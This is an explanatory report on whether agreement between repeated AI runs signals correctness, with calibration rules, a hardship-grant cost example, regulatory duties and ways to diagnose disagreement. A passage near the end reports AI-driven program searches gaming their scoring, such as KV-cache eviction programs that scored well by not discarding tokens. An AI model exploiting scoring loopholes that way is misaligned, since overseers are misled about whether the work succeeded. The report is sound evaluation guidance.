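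Part of this consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Both models avoided option D regardless of its content.

Nobody recorded the exact model versions for the course data, and a few GPQA questions appear to have wrong reference answers. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with a recorded version of each model. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but not more accurate.

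### Newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are far behind the best models of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, so their unanimous answers are right more often, but their agreement may not be a better guide to which answers are right.

Ding ran a small check on three newer Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. That error rate is lower than GPT-4.1's 48%, but Opus was wrong on only 42% of all the questions, so high agreement again multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.3. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time, compared with 37% overall, a factor of about 2.3. With only 48 questions, we can't tell whether the difference between the two models would hold elsewhere.

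Organisations without an answer key often use agreement to decide which AI answers or judgements to trust. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) examined how many errors this lets through. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams, and varied each question in up to ten ways, for example by reordering the options, paraphrasing the question or translating it. Because the inputs varied, the test was stricter than a check that repeats identical inputs.

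Only 8.7% of the models' 23,170 results were wrong. A filter that accepted results with a consistency score of at least 0.8 (1 means that all the answers matched) would have accepted 89.7% of all results. The error rate would have been 5.8% among accepted results, about a third lower than without the filter, and 33.7% among rejected ones. But because the filter would have accepted so many results, they would still have included 60% of all errors.

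Raising the agreement threshold from 0.8 to a perfect score would have reduced consistent errors only from 5.2% to 5.05% of all results. In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant of the question. Checking against a second model would also have missed many of them, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made consistent errors on the same item about 3.5 times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

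In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term *self-consistent errors* for wrong answers that a model repeats across runs that involve chance. They found that these errors stay as frequent, or become more frequent, as models get larger. Four common error-detection methods, including some that do not rely on consistency, struggled to detect them. A detector that also used information from a second model did better.

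### Where agreement works well

In some settings, agreement is a much better guide. The clearest example is how Chatrath and colleagues produced their reference verdicts. They used three models, each from a different developer, which agreed unanimously on 556 of 750 cases. Clinicians then gave their own verdicts on a sample. They agreed with the models on all 46 unanimous cases, but agreed with the majority on only 18 of the 24 cases where the models split two to one. In the other six, they sided with the outvoted model.

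The cases where the models disagreed were also harder for people. Two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of the verdicts, but less often on cases where the models had disagreed.

A record of 46 out of 46 is impressive, but the zero-dissent formula still allows an error rate of about 6%. The clinicians also worked from the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves, so they could have missed evidence that all three models overlooked. The detailed marking criteria may explain part of the success, because they make it less likely that several models will misunderstand a question in the same way.

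Agreement can also be useful for predictive models. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks to classify medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Almost all the networks within a group were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, yet they often disagreed about individual patients, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. Only 1.2% of images received conflicting predictions in one group that classified blood cells, compared with half in one that looked for tumours in breast ultrasound scans.

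The researchers then formed panels of two, five or ten networks and accepted a prediction only if the whole panel agreed. In general, the accepted predictions were more accurate than those of a single network, but this left more images for a doctor to read. Chest X-rays were a partial exception because every network misclassified many of the same images, and no panel could flag those.

Agreement can also help decide which inputs need more runs, even when it's a poor reason to trust an answer. Ding simulated a system that stops repeating runs once a consensus has formed. It used 60% fewer runs than always doing 50, without making more errors. If the first 15 runs agree, 35 more are unlikely to change the most common answer, whether it is right or wrong.

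### When disagreement equals the error rate

Under certain conditions, the disagreement rate between runs can show how often a model is wrong without anyone knowing the right answers. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of neural networks on the same photographs with different random choices, then counted how often the two gave different labels to new photographs. The disagreement rate was close to the share of new photographs that each network got wrong.

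| What differed between the two networks | Average error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| The training data themselves | 34.1% | 35.4% |

This is surprising because two networks' error rates don't determine how often they disagree. If each gets a third of the photographs wrong, they might make the same mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on entirely different photographs and disagree on two thirds of them.

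Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are *calibrated* as a group. Networks are calibrated in this sense if, among the cases where a share *q* of all the networks that training could produce choose a certain label, that label is right in a share *q*. For a yes-or-no question, the proof is short and starts with all the cases where a share *q* of the networks answer yes.

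1. Two networks picked at random disagree if one says yes and the other no. This can happen in two ways, so the probability is 2*q*(1 − *q*).
2. Because the group is calibrated, yes is the right answer in a share *q* of these cases. There, a random network is wrong with probability 1 − *q*.
3. In the remaining share 1 − *q*, the right answer is no, and a random network is wrong with probability *q*.
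4. The overall error rate is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, which is also 2*q*(1 − *q*).

For example, if 80% of the networks say yes, both rates are 32%. The two rates match for every value of *q*, so they also match over all the cases.

The condition is demanding. If every network gives the same answer, *q* is 1, and calibration requires that answer to be right every time. The equality therefore depends on unanimous errors being rare, and a team using a repeated-run check would like to know whether they are.

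The language models above did not meet this condition. In Yorke's unchanged repeats, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels, but about 30% of the labels differed from the human ones. In the hospital audits, two runs of GPT-5.5 disagreed on somewhere between 15% and 23% of cases, while a single run was wrong on 28%. The disagreement rate would have underestimated the error rate in both studies, by a factor of about 11 in Yorke's experiment.

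Kirsch and Gal (2022) criticise the theory on several grounds in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They show that the equality follows almost immediately from the definition of calibration, so it explains less than it seems to. They also tested 25 networks and found that calibration got worse on photographs where the networks disagreed more, and worse still on photographs from a different source, which are the situations where a team would most want a warning.

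Kirsch and Gal's most practical objection is that the method is circular. To know whether the networks are calibrated on new data, a team needs the right answers for those data, and with them it could measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think calibration is a safe assumption when the new cases resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal's own results still showed error rising almost in a straight line with disagreement. The pattern is real for this kind of network, but the theory can't be used to predict when it will appear.

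Even where the rates of disagreement and error match, they match only on average. On some photographs the networks disagree more often than they are wrong, on others less often, and the differences cancel out. A hospital could use the method to estimate that a model is wrong on about 10% of scans, but not to find out which ones.

### When agreement stops being informative

The odds calculation makes it possible to compare several of these studies, although they tested different tasks and counted agreement in different ways.

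| System and test | Cases in agreement | Wrong answers in agreement | Effect of agreement on the odds of being right | Effect of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, eight configurations (Yorke) | 76% | 52% | × 1.6 | ÷ 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5, three runs (Chatrath and colleagues) | 77% | 48% | × 1.8 | ÷ 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, three runs (Chatrath and colleagues) | 78% | 64% | × 1.3 | ÷ 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, varied questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 90% | 60% | × 1.5 | ÷ 5.3 |
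| GPT-4.1, at least 40 of 50 answers the same (Ding) | 77% | 71% | × 1.2 | ÷ 1.7 |

In every row, disagreement changed the odds more than agreement did. The probability that a recommendation is correct when runs agree also depends on how accurate the system usually is. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises that probability from 50% to 60%, from 70% to 78%, and from 95% to 97%. An adjudicator who sees ten matching recommendations can't calculate how likely they are to be correct without knowing the system's usual accuracy.

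Agreement is most informative when right answers tend to repeat and wrong ones vary. This is more likely when a question has many possible answers. For every model and prompt in Ding's data, agreement predicted correctness better on the AIME problems, which have a thousand possible answers, than on the four-option science questions. Agreement is also more informative if the runs differ in ways that could expose a mistake, such as the order of the options, the wording or the model.

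Agreement becomes uninformative, or *saturates*, when a system gives the same answer nearly every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Yorke's five unchanged runs were close to saturation, and more runs of the same kind would not have helped much. A team in this position can learn more by checking a sample of the unanimous answers against the facts.

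## Choosing the level of agreement at which to rely on a recommendation

An organisation that runs an AI system on thousands of cases usually can't have a person check every recommendation. It can instead set a *cut-off*, a level of agreement at or above which staff accept a recommendation without review. No single percentage suits every system. In Ding's data, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova applied a similar cut-off to newer models' answers to finance questions, and 5.8% of the accepted results were wrong.

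A percentage also means little without the number of runs, since three matching runs out of three and 30 out of 30 are both 100%. The acceptable error rate also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A rate of 5% may be tolerable in a program that sorts letters by topic, but not in one that recommends drug doses. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, therefore bases acceptance thresholds on how much risk is tolerable in the field where the system will work. A team that has past cases with known right answers can use them to calculate such a threshold.

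### The calibration procedure

*Calibration cases* are past cases with known right answers, which show how often the system is correct at each level of agreement. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect calibration cases that resemble the ones the system will face, leaving out any that the team used to build the system or adjust its prompt.
2. Run the system on every case the same number of times, with the settings it will have in real use.
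3. Sort the cases into groups by modal share, with boundaries chosen before anyone sees which recommendations were right.
4. In each group, count how often the most common recommendation was wrong, and calculate the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for that error rate.
5. Estimate *L*, the average loss from a wrong recommendation, and *r*, the cost of reviewing one.
6. Accept recommendations without review only in groups where the upper limit multiplied by *L* is less than *r*.

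The last step compares two costs. If *p* is the accuracy in a group, a share 1 − *p* of its recommendations are wrong, so accepting one without review costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. Reviewing it costs *r*, whether or not it was wrong. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *r*

or, put another way, when the error rate is below *r*/*L*. The costs can be in money, hours or any other unit, as long as both use the same one. The cost of review should include any harm from the delay.

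The upper limit is a precaution, because a group's observed error rate may be low by luck. A team that cared only about the lowest expected cost could use the observed rate. But a cut-off may stay in place for months, and no one checks the recommendations it lets through.

The rule assumes that review catches every error. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) makes the same assumption for doubtful predictions sent to experts. If reviewers catch only a share *s* of the errors, accepting without review is cheaper whenever the error rate is below *r*/(*sL*). For example, if reviewers catch 80%, an allowed error rate of 10% rises to 12.5%. The allowed rate rises because review achieves less for the same money, not because the system is safer. If the errors that reviewers miss are too costly, the organisation needs better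 reviewers or a different system.

An average loss can also hide rare, expensive mistakes. If 99% of mistakes cost £300 each and 1% cost £20,000, the average is about £500. When staff can tell in advance which cases could lead to the expensive mistakes, they should review all of those cases and apply the cut-off only to the rest. Badagi and colleagues recommend something similar for scoring AI outputs, with some requirements that an output must meet however well it scores on everything else.

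### An example with 400 cases

Suppose a local authority uses an AI system to recommend whether to approve applications for hardship grants. The authority runs the system ten times on each of 400 past applications that senior staff have examined thoroughly. The upper limits in the table use the Agresti–Coull method.

| Runs that agreed | Cases | Most common recommendation right | Error rate | Upper limit |
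|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 220 | 209 | 5% | 9% |
| Eight or nine | 100 | 82 | 18% | 27% |
| Seven or fewer | 80 | 44 | 45% | 56% |

A review costs £50 and a wrong decision costs £500 on average, so the allowed error rate is 50/500, or 10%. Only the unanimous cases meet this limit. If a wrong decision cost £2,000, the limit would be 2.5% and no group would meet it.

The total cost of each policy over the 400 cases shows what is at stake.

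| Policy | Errors that get through | Reviews | Cost if *L* = £500 | Cost if *L* = £2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 65 | 0 | £32,500 | £130,000 |
| Accept if at least eight runs agree | 29 | 80 | £18,500 | £62,000 |
| Accept only if all ten agree | 11 | 180 | £14,500 | £31,000 |
| Review everything | 0 | 400 | £20,000 | £20,000 |

With the smaller loss, accepting unanimous recommendations saves £5,500 compared with reviewing every case. But it requires 3,600 more runs than running the system once per case, so the saving disappears if a run costs more than about £1.50. With the larger loss, the authority should review every case, so repeating the runs would not reduce the number of reviews.

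Banerjee and colleagues use *audit risk* for an error that gets through and *audit cost* for an unnecessary review. Under the unanimous cut-off, the authority would have 11 audit risks and 126 audit costs, since 126 of the 180 reviewed recommendations were right. Those 126 reviews cost £6,300, but nobody could have known in advance which ones were unnecessary, and the other 54 prevented losses of £27,000.

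The number of calibration cases affects which groups pass. If the authority had only a quarter as many, it might see three errors in 55 unanimous cases. The observed error rate would be about the same, but the upper limit would be 15%, and the group would fail. More cases would fix that problem but would not help with the £2,000 loss, because if the true error rate is about 5%, the upper limit will approach 5% as cases accumulate and never fall below 2.5%.

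When mistakes are very expensive, calibration takes many cases. Even if the system makes no errors, the formula for zero dissent requires 119 unanimous cases to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2.5%. If a mistake costs 1,000 times as much as a review, about 3,000 are needed. Few organisations have that many past cases with dependable answers, so most should plan to review every decision of this kind.

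### How many cases go to review

The unanimous cut-off sends 45% of applications to reviewers. If the authority has staff to review only 20%, it should review the 80 cases where the runs agreed least, which contain 36 of the 65 errors. Hiring reviewers for the other 100 cases would pay for itself, because each review costs £50 and prevents an average loss of £90.

Asking the existing staff to review all 180 cases could leave more errors than asking them to review only the 80 least certain. Suppose they would catch every error in 80 careful reviews, but only 60% of the errors if they rushed through 180. About 33 errors would then remain in total after the rushed reviews, compared with 29 after the careful ones.

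A cut-off can also send far more or far fewer cases to review than expected. Yorke tested a rule that used the model's probabilities instead of repeated runs. The rule flagged a label if the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code, at a chosen point in its answer, was below 0.99. In the default configuration, it flagged 36.0% of labels, and 83.6% of the rest matched the human labels, compared with 69.6% overall. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, it flagged only 0.9%, and the accuracy of the rest barely changed. Across the eight configurations, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

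Part of the difference may come from the method, because when a model reasons first, the score may be measured before it gives its final answer. But a manager who knew only that the system sent every label below 0.99 to a person could not have known whether that meant 11 or nearly 500 of the 1,200 labels. Before adopting a cut-off, a team should apply it to the calibration cases and count both the cases sent for review and the errors that remain.

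Using more models can reduce missed errors. Banerjee and colleagues combined models that were about equally accurate but sometimes disagreed. Their measure reflects how clearly the models favour one answer and how much a slight change in the input shifts each model's prediction. Compared with checking a single model, this let substantially fewer errors escape review but sent moderately more cases to experts. Smaller groups of models typically caused fewer unnecessary reviews than the full range of possible models would have, but they missed more errors. Even the full range would miss errors that all the models share.

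### Accuracy on the easy cases

The system was right in 95% of the 220 unanimous cases, but in 84% of all 400. The difference comes entirely from leaving out the harder cases, as in Yorke's experiment. After adopting the unanimous cut-off, the authority should therefore publish both figures, rather than announce only that its system is 95% accurate.

The 95% is also an average, and it may hide a type of case that the system consistently gets wrong. In Yorke's experiment, 79% of all unanimous labels matched the human ones, but the rate was far lower for the 60 questions that human coders had filed under public lands. The eight configurations gave those questions 480 labels, of which only 40 matched. Each question with a matching unanimous label accounts for eight of the 40, so there were at most five such questions. About half of the 60 questions had unanimous labels, so at most about one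 in six of those labels matched the human ones.

A team can look for such groups by breaking down the errors in its calibration cases by type. But each type needs enough cases, and small groups will often fail the test simply because their upper limits are high. The cautious choice is to send those cases to review until more evidence is available.

### When the cases or the model change

The error rate at a fixed cut-off can rise above the allowed limit if the mix of applicants changes. Suppose 200 of the authority's 220 unanimous cases came from employees, with four errors, and 20 came from self-employed people, with seven. The error rates are 2% and 35%. If self-employed applicants later make up 30% of the unanimous cases, the overall error rate will be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 35% = 11.9%, above the allowed 10%. The runs would still be unanimous, so the level of agreement would not show the increase.

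Updates to the model are another danger, and Badagi and colleagues point out that a provider can make them without telling its customers. Even an improved model can make an old cut-off unsafe. Suppose a new version gets 60 of the 400 calibration cases wrong instead of 65, but is unanimous on 320 cases, including 38 of the errors. Under the old cut-off, the authority would accept all 38 of those errors, up from 11, and the error rate among unanimous cases would be 12%. Total costs would rise from £14,500 to £23,000.

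The best protection is to keep the model version fixed where the provider allows it and to repeat the calibration whenever the version, prompt or settings change. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 30*, part of an Australian government standard, suggests comparing two versions of a system on the same historical data. Badagi and colleagues recommend running the failed cases several times on both the old and new models, because a new model that passes 95% of tests in a single run may pass only 70% when the tests are repeated.

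Monitoring the system in use is slower but can catch changes that nobody announced. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for the UK public sector, recommends tracking the *override rate*, the share of AI decisions that people reverse. In the example, reviewers who caught every error would reverse 54 of 180 recommendations, so a rate of 30% would be normal and a sudden change would be a reason to investigate. But reviewers see only the cases where the runs disagreed, so the override rate doesn't measure errors in the unanimous ones.

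To find those errors, the authority has to check a random sample of the recommendations it would otherwise accept. Checking one in 20 would add only 11 reviews for every 400 applications. However, the authority needs roughly 200 checks to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 12%, and collecting them would take about 7,000 applications. Rerunning the calibration cases after a known update gives an answer much sooner, but it cannot reveal a change in the applicants, so the authority needs both methods.

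### When there is no right answer

The agency choosing sites for three clinics has no calibration cases, because nobody knows which sites were right in comparable areas. It therefore can't estimate *p* or use the cost rule. Seven of the ten runs chose A, B and D, but the agency can't infer from this that the plan has a 70% chance of being the best.

If nearly all runs give the same recommendation, the agency can reasonably tell the public that the result did not depend on chance variation in a single run. This also matters for fairness, since two people in identical circumstances should not receive different decisions because of a random seed. High agreement does not justify skipping review when nobody has measured how often agreed recommendations are wrong, though low agreement is a good reason to examine a case more closely.

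Sometimes a team can substitute expert judgment for the right answer. It can ask experts whether each recommendation is acceptable, without telling them how many runs agreed, and use the share they accept in place of *p*. The resulting cut-off shows when the system is likely to satisfy those experts, who may miss some errors themselves. For forecasts, the team can record the level of agreement now and calibrate once the outcomes are known. This works less well when the decision affects which outcomes people can observe. If a lender refuses a loan, nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

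An organisation may also care more about a conclusion drawn from all the recommendations than about individual ones. About a quarter of the parliamentary questions received different labels from different configurations, but Yorke found that the same five topics were the most common every time. An analyst could report that finding without worrying much about the choice of configuration. The order of the top two topics was less reliable, since it reversed in three of the eight configurations. It stayed the same in all five repeats with nothing changed, so a repeated-run check alone would have made the order look more reliable than it was.

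### What law and official guidance require

Yorke reviewed 19 UK and 18 EU documents and found no common statistic for reporting agreement between runs. Under these documents, organisations are generally expected to test AI systems but can largely choose their own measures and thresholds. Yorke coded the documents with help from AI and checked every entry, but no second person coded them independently. The review also covers only what organisations are expected to do, not what they do in practice.

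The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement. It applies its strictest rules to *high-risk* systems, which include those for certain sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and some that are part of regulated products. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out three relevant duties:

- Under Article 9(5), the risk that remains after safeguards must be one that is "judged to be acceptable".
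- Under Article 9(6), testing must ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose".
- Under Article 9(8), testing must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit that purpose, and must take place before the system goes on the market or into service.

The article does not define "consistently" or mention repeated runs, so ten matching runs would not by themselves prove compliance. A repeated-run check is one way to collect evidence of consistency. The calibration procedure also fits the wording of Article 9(8) if the team sets the threshold before testing, for example by requiring the upper limit of the error rate among unanimous cases to be below 10%.

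These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. High-risk systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

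The testing duties fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. Yorke explains that a public body may itself be the provider if it builds its own classifier on a bought-in model.

UK guidance is more specific about repetition but is not binding. The advice to repeat prompts, which Yorke found, comes from *Auditing AI Systems*, a guide by six national audit offices, including the UK's. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* page describes a catalogue it developed with the audit offices of five other countries. The catalogue covers evaluation before launch, control of changes and monitoring of live systems. A public body that keeps its calibration results would therefore have useful evidence to show an auditor.

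According to Yorke, in the UK testing framework's example of a pass mark, a system passes if reviewers find over 80% of a sample of its outputs acceptable. This figure measures the quality of outputs rather than agreement between runs, and the framework does not present it as a standard for every system. The grant system would pass because 84% of its recommendations were right, but accepting all of them would cost more than twice as much as using the unanimous cut-off. Under the cost rule, a 20% error rate is acceptable only if a mistake costs less than five times as much as a review.

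Boban describes the framework as a tool that departments can adapt, with more rigorous testing for systems that could do more harm. Under the framework, teams should write down their performance targets at the start of a project and retest when the data or model changes. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), the official announcement of the framework, also stresses that showing once that a system works is not enough.

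Yorke suggests that public bodies keep a short record of how they tested a system, including the intended use, the exact model version and configuration, the test cases and any exclusions, the results, the rule for sending cases to review, who is responsible, and what would trigger further action. For the grant system, the record would show that the authority accepts only recommendations that are unanimous across ten runs, that 11 of 220 such recommendations were wrong, and that it assumed a loss of £500 per mistake. An applicant or auditor could then challenge the £500 as well as the test results. Yorke has not tested whether such records lead to better decisions.

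## Finding out why the runs disagree

Counting the recommendations shows that the runs disagree, but not why. The clinic planner recommended sites A, B and D in seven runs, A, B and E in two, and C, F and G in one. A software fault, a close decision or a vague request could each have produced that pattern.

The table lists five causes in the order a team should check them. The early checks usually take little effort, and skipping them can make the later ones misleading. For example, a run that stopped halfway might look like evidence that the question has more than one good answer.

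| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in a run | The log shows a different version, an error or an output that stops short | Repeat the run under the intended conditions |
| An unfinished search | Scores differ by more than their uncertainty | Run the weaker searches for longer |
| A near-tie | Scores differ by less than their uncertainty | Rescore the recommendations with one common evaluation |
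| Data too thin to settle the matter | Equally accurate models disagree about the case | Change doubtful data within plausible limits, or collect more |
| A question that is ambiguous or turns on values | Runs make different assumptions or favour different goals | Spell out each reading or weighting and run each several times |

A single set of runs can disagree for more than one reason, so each rival recommendation needs its own explanation.

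### Faulty runs

Staff can find most faults in the logs. For each run, they should confirm the software version, inputs, settings and seed, and check that the run finished normally. A language model that reaches its length limit may stop before it gives a recommendation, and a program that extracts the answer may then record an option the model had mentioned but not recommended. For retrained models, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging each source of randomness separately, along with the software and hardware. One general seed may not be enough to recreate a run.

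The logs of all ten runs need the same scrutiny. If the clinic staff look for faults only in the run that chose C, F and G, they may find a reason to drop it that also applies to some of the other nine. The team should write down in advance a rule for dropping or repeating a run, and the rule should depend on the log, not the recommendation.

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) followed a rule for handling missing responses. Each of its 450 runs collected responses from 16 language models. If a model returned nothing usable, the researchers tried again up to four times, then went ahead with the other 15 and recorded which one was missing. This happened in 40 runs, all within one stretch of the experiment, and the same model was missing in 38 of them, which suggests a temporary problem at the provider rather than something about the cases. The researchers did not fill the gaps later,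 because that would have applied an unplanned procedure only to the failures.

If the logs show that all ten clinic runs used the same version and inputs and finished normally, the staff can rule out these faults and look at the plans themselves.

### Rescoring the clinic plans

Each run may have scored its plan differently, for instance by estimating journey times from its own random sample of patients, so the staff need to rescore all three plans with the same evaluation. Suppose higher scores are better and the uncertainty is 2 points, so a smaller gap between two plans could be due to scoring error.

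| Plan | Runs | Common score | Gap from A, B, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 7 | 100.0 | – |
| A, B, E | 2 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| C, F, G | 1 | 91.0 | 9.0 |

Plans A, B, D and A, B, E are nearly tied, because the gap of 0.3 is far smaller than the uncertainty. The count of seven to two doesn't show that either plan is better, since an optimiser can reach one of two equally good plans more often because more of its possible routes lead there.

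The plan C, F and G scored nine points lower, which is more than error in the scores can explain. The run that chose it probably stopped before it found anything better. To check, the staff can repeat that run with the same seed and let it continue longer. If it then finds a plan that scores about 100, the original run stopped too early.

If the longer run stays at C, F and G, it may be stuck. That plan shares no sites with A, B and D, so the planner would have to replace all three, and the plans in between may score worse. Restarting with a new seed would then work better than running the search longer. The planner's own formula may also score C, F and G above A, B and D. In that case the formula and the common evaluation measure different things, and a longer search won't help.

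The uncertainty itself has to come from somewhere. If it comes from random noise in the evaluation, the staff can measure it by scoring the same plan several times. Let σ be the standard deviation of those scores. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of σ√2, and noise alone will produce a gap larger than

1.96 × σ × √2

only about 5% of the time. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual counting by AI models, used this rule. Three repeats of every combination of model and condition gave a pooled σ of 0.70 percentage points, so two single runs had to differ by about 1.9 points to count as different. An evaluation of the clinic plans with a similar σ would have an uncertainty of about 2 points.

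Pooling gives a steadier estimate than three repeats of one combination, but it hides large differences between models. In *DecoyCount*, σ ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points across combinations. The formula also accounts only for random noise, not errors in the data.

### Looking for other near-ties

Ten runs may not reveal every plan that is about as good as the best. There are only 56 ways to choose three sites from eight, so the staff could score them all if the common evaluation is quick. For larger problems, some commercial optimisers can list several of the best plans they find. The staff could test for near-ties directly by requesting every plan within 2 points of the best, though only an exhaustive method can show that no near-ties were missed.

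*An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) shows what an optimiser can miss when it reports a single plan. In its example, the optimiser maximises a main goal, but the formula omits a second goal that people care about. In one version, many plans reach the maximum of 100 on the main goal, while their scores on the second range from 1 to 100. The software picks one of these plans arbitrarily.

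They then change one constraint slightly. Now only one plan scores 100 on the main goal, and it scores 1 on the second. Another plan scores 99 on the main goal and 100 on the second. A small error in the data could easily account for the one-point difference on the main goal, yet an optimiser that reports only the best plan would never show the alternative. The example is artificial, but the paper applies the same reasoning to electricity networks, where the number of equally good plans can grow quickly. If each of two parts of a network has several good arrangements, every combination of them may be a good plan for the whole network.

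### When the dissenting run is the best one

Now suppose the plan C, F and G had scored 106.0 instead of 91.0. Its six-point lead over A, B and D would be three times the uncertainty. The one run that chose it would have found the best plan, and the other nine would be the unfinished searches, but a vote would discard the best plan by seven runs to one.

The number of runs that missed the plan is not evidence against it. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of finding the plan, ten runs will all miss it 35% of the time. By the restart formula, the staff would need 44 runs to be 99% sure of finding it.

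Even a powerful search can stop at a mediocre result. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score well. One problem was to find the smallest set of points with a certain geometric property in a grid of *q*<sup>2</sup> points. At first, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points roughly proportional to *q* log *q*. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points, which is far more when *q* is large. It immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known result. When a good solution is already known, comparing results with it is a better test of whether a search has finished than checking whether runs agree.

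### Checking an unusually high score

The staff should not adopt C, F and G because of its score alone. An optimiser selects plans that score well, even when the score is high only because of a mistake in the formula or the data. If the journey times to site F were missing and the software treated the blanks as zero minutes, plans that include F would score misleadingly well, and a more thorough search would be more likely to find them. The common evaluation would repeat the mistake if it used the same file.

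*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes four searches for a program that discards most of a language model's working memory without making the model much worse. Two of the searches produced programs that scored 95.6 when they were supposed to discard 88% of the stored tokens, compared with 95.7 when nothing was discarded.

The researchers found this suspiciously close, so they inspected the programs and found that neither was discarding any tokens. An edit had removed the code that limited how many tokens to keep, and the scoring software did not check how many were kept. After the researchers fixed the error, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.5 of a program the team already had. The two searches exploited the same loophole despite having different settings, so their agreement did not protect against the error.

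Georgiev and colleagues had similar problems with AlphaEvolve. In some cases a condition had to hold everywhere, but the scoring software checked it only at selected points, so a solution could break it between those points. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) warns that even a perfect score can come from tests that are too easy or from a defect in the scoring.

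For the clinics, three checks would catch many such errors:

1. Confirm that the plan meets every basic requirement, such as three different sites that are all available and within budget.
2. Find out which part of the score puts the plan ahead, and check the data behind it. If the whole lead comes from journey times to F, those times need checking first.
3. Score the plan again with separately written software and, where possible, data from another source.

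If the evaluation involves chance, the third check should also use new random numbers, because the highest of many noisy scores is often partly due to luck.

Another AI system can do some of this work. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a separate AI agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the evaluation and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The search does not build on candidates that the agent flags. Such a reviewer may miss the same errors as the system it checks, so a person should still review high-stakes plans.

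### Data too thin to settle the matter

Whether a near-tie matters depends on the size of the uncertainty. With an uncertainty of 2 points, the plan with A, B and D could be up to 2.3 points better than the plan with A, B and E, or up to 1.7 points worse, so the choice makes little difference on this measure. If the uncertainty were 20 points, the plans could differ greatly despite the same gap of 0.3. The staff would then have a problem with their data and couldn't conclude that the plans were equally good.

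They can test for this by rescoring the plans with the lowest and highest plausible population forecasts. If D is well ahead with one forecast and E with the other, the choice depends on information the agency doesn't yet have.

Thin data can cause predictive multiplicity, in which several predictive models fit the data about equally well but disagree about a case. Chance in training then determines which model the organisation gets. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom five of ten equally good models would accept and five would reject. It also tests slightly altered versions of each case. If the models agree about an applicant but disagree about someone almost identical, their agreement about the first applicant is fragile.

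Apicella and colleagues measured how often such conflicts arise. For each of five datasets, they trained groups of 100 neural networks, varying only one source of randomness in some groups and every source in others. Among networks of similar accuracy, they counted the cases on which at least two disagreed. The share reached about 50% for a set of everyday photographs but was usually below 20% for pictures of clothing. This measure is strict because a case counts even if only one network differs from the rest.

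On the three non-image datasets, varying the starting weights caused more disagreement than varying the order of the data or which parts of the network were temporarily switched off during training. In several datasets, nearly all the networks agreed on most cases, and the conflicts were concentrated in a small group. An average disagreement rate would therefore be a poor guide to a particular applicant or patient, so the team has to look at the individual case.

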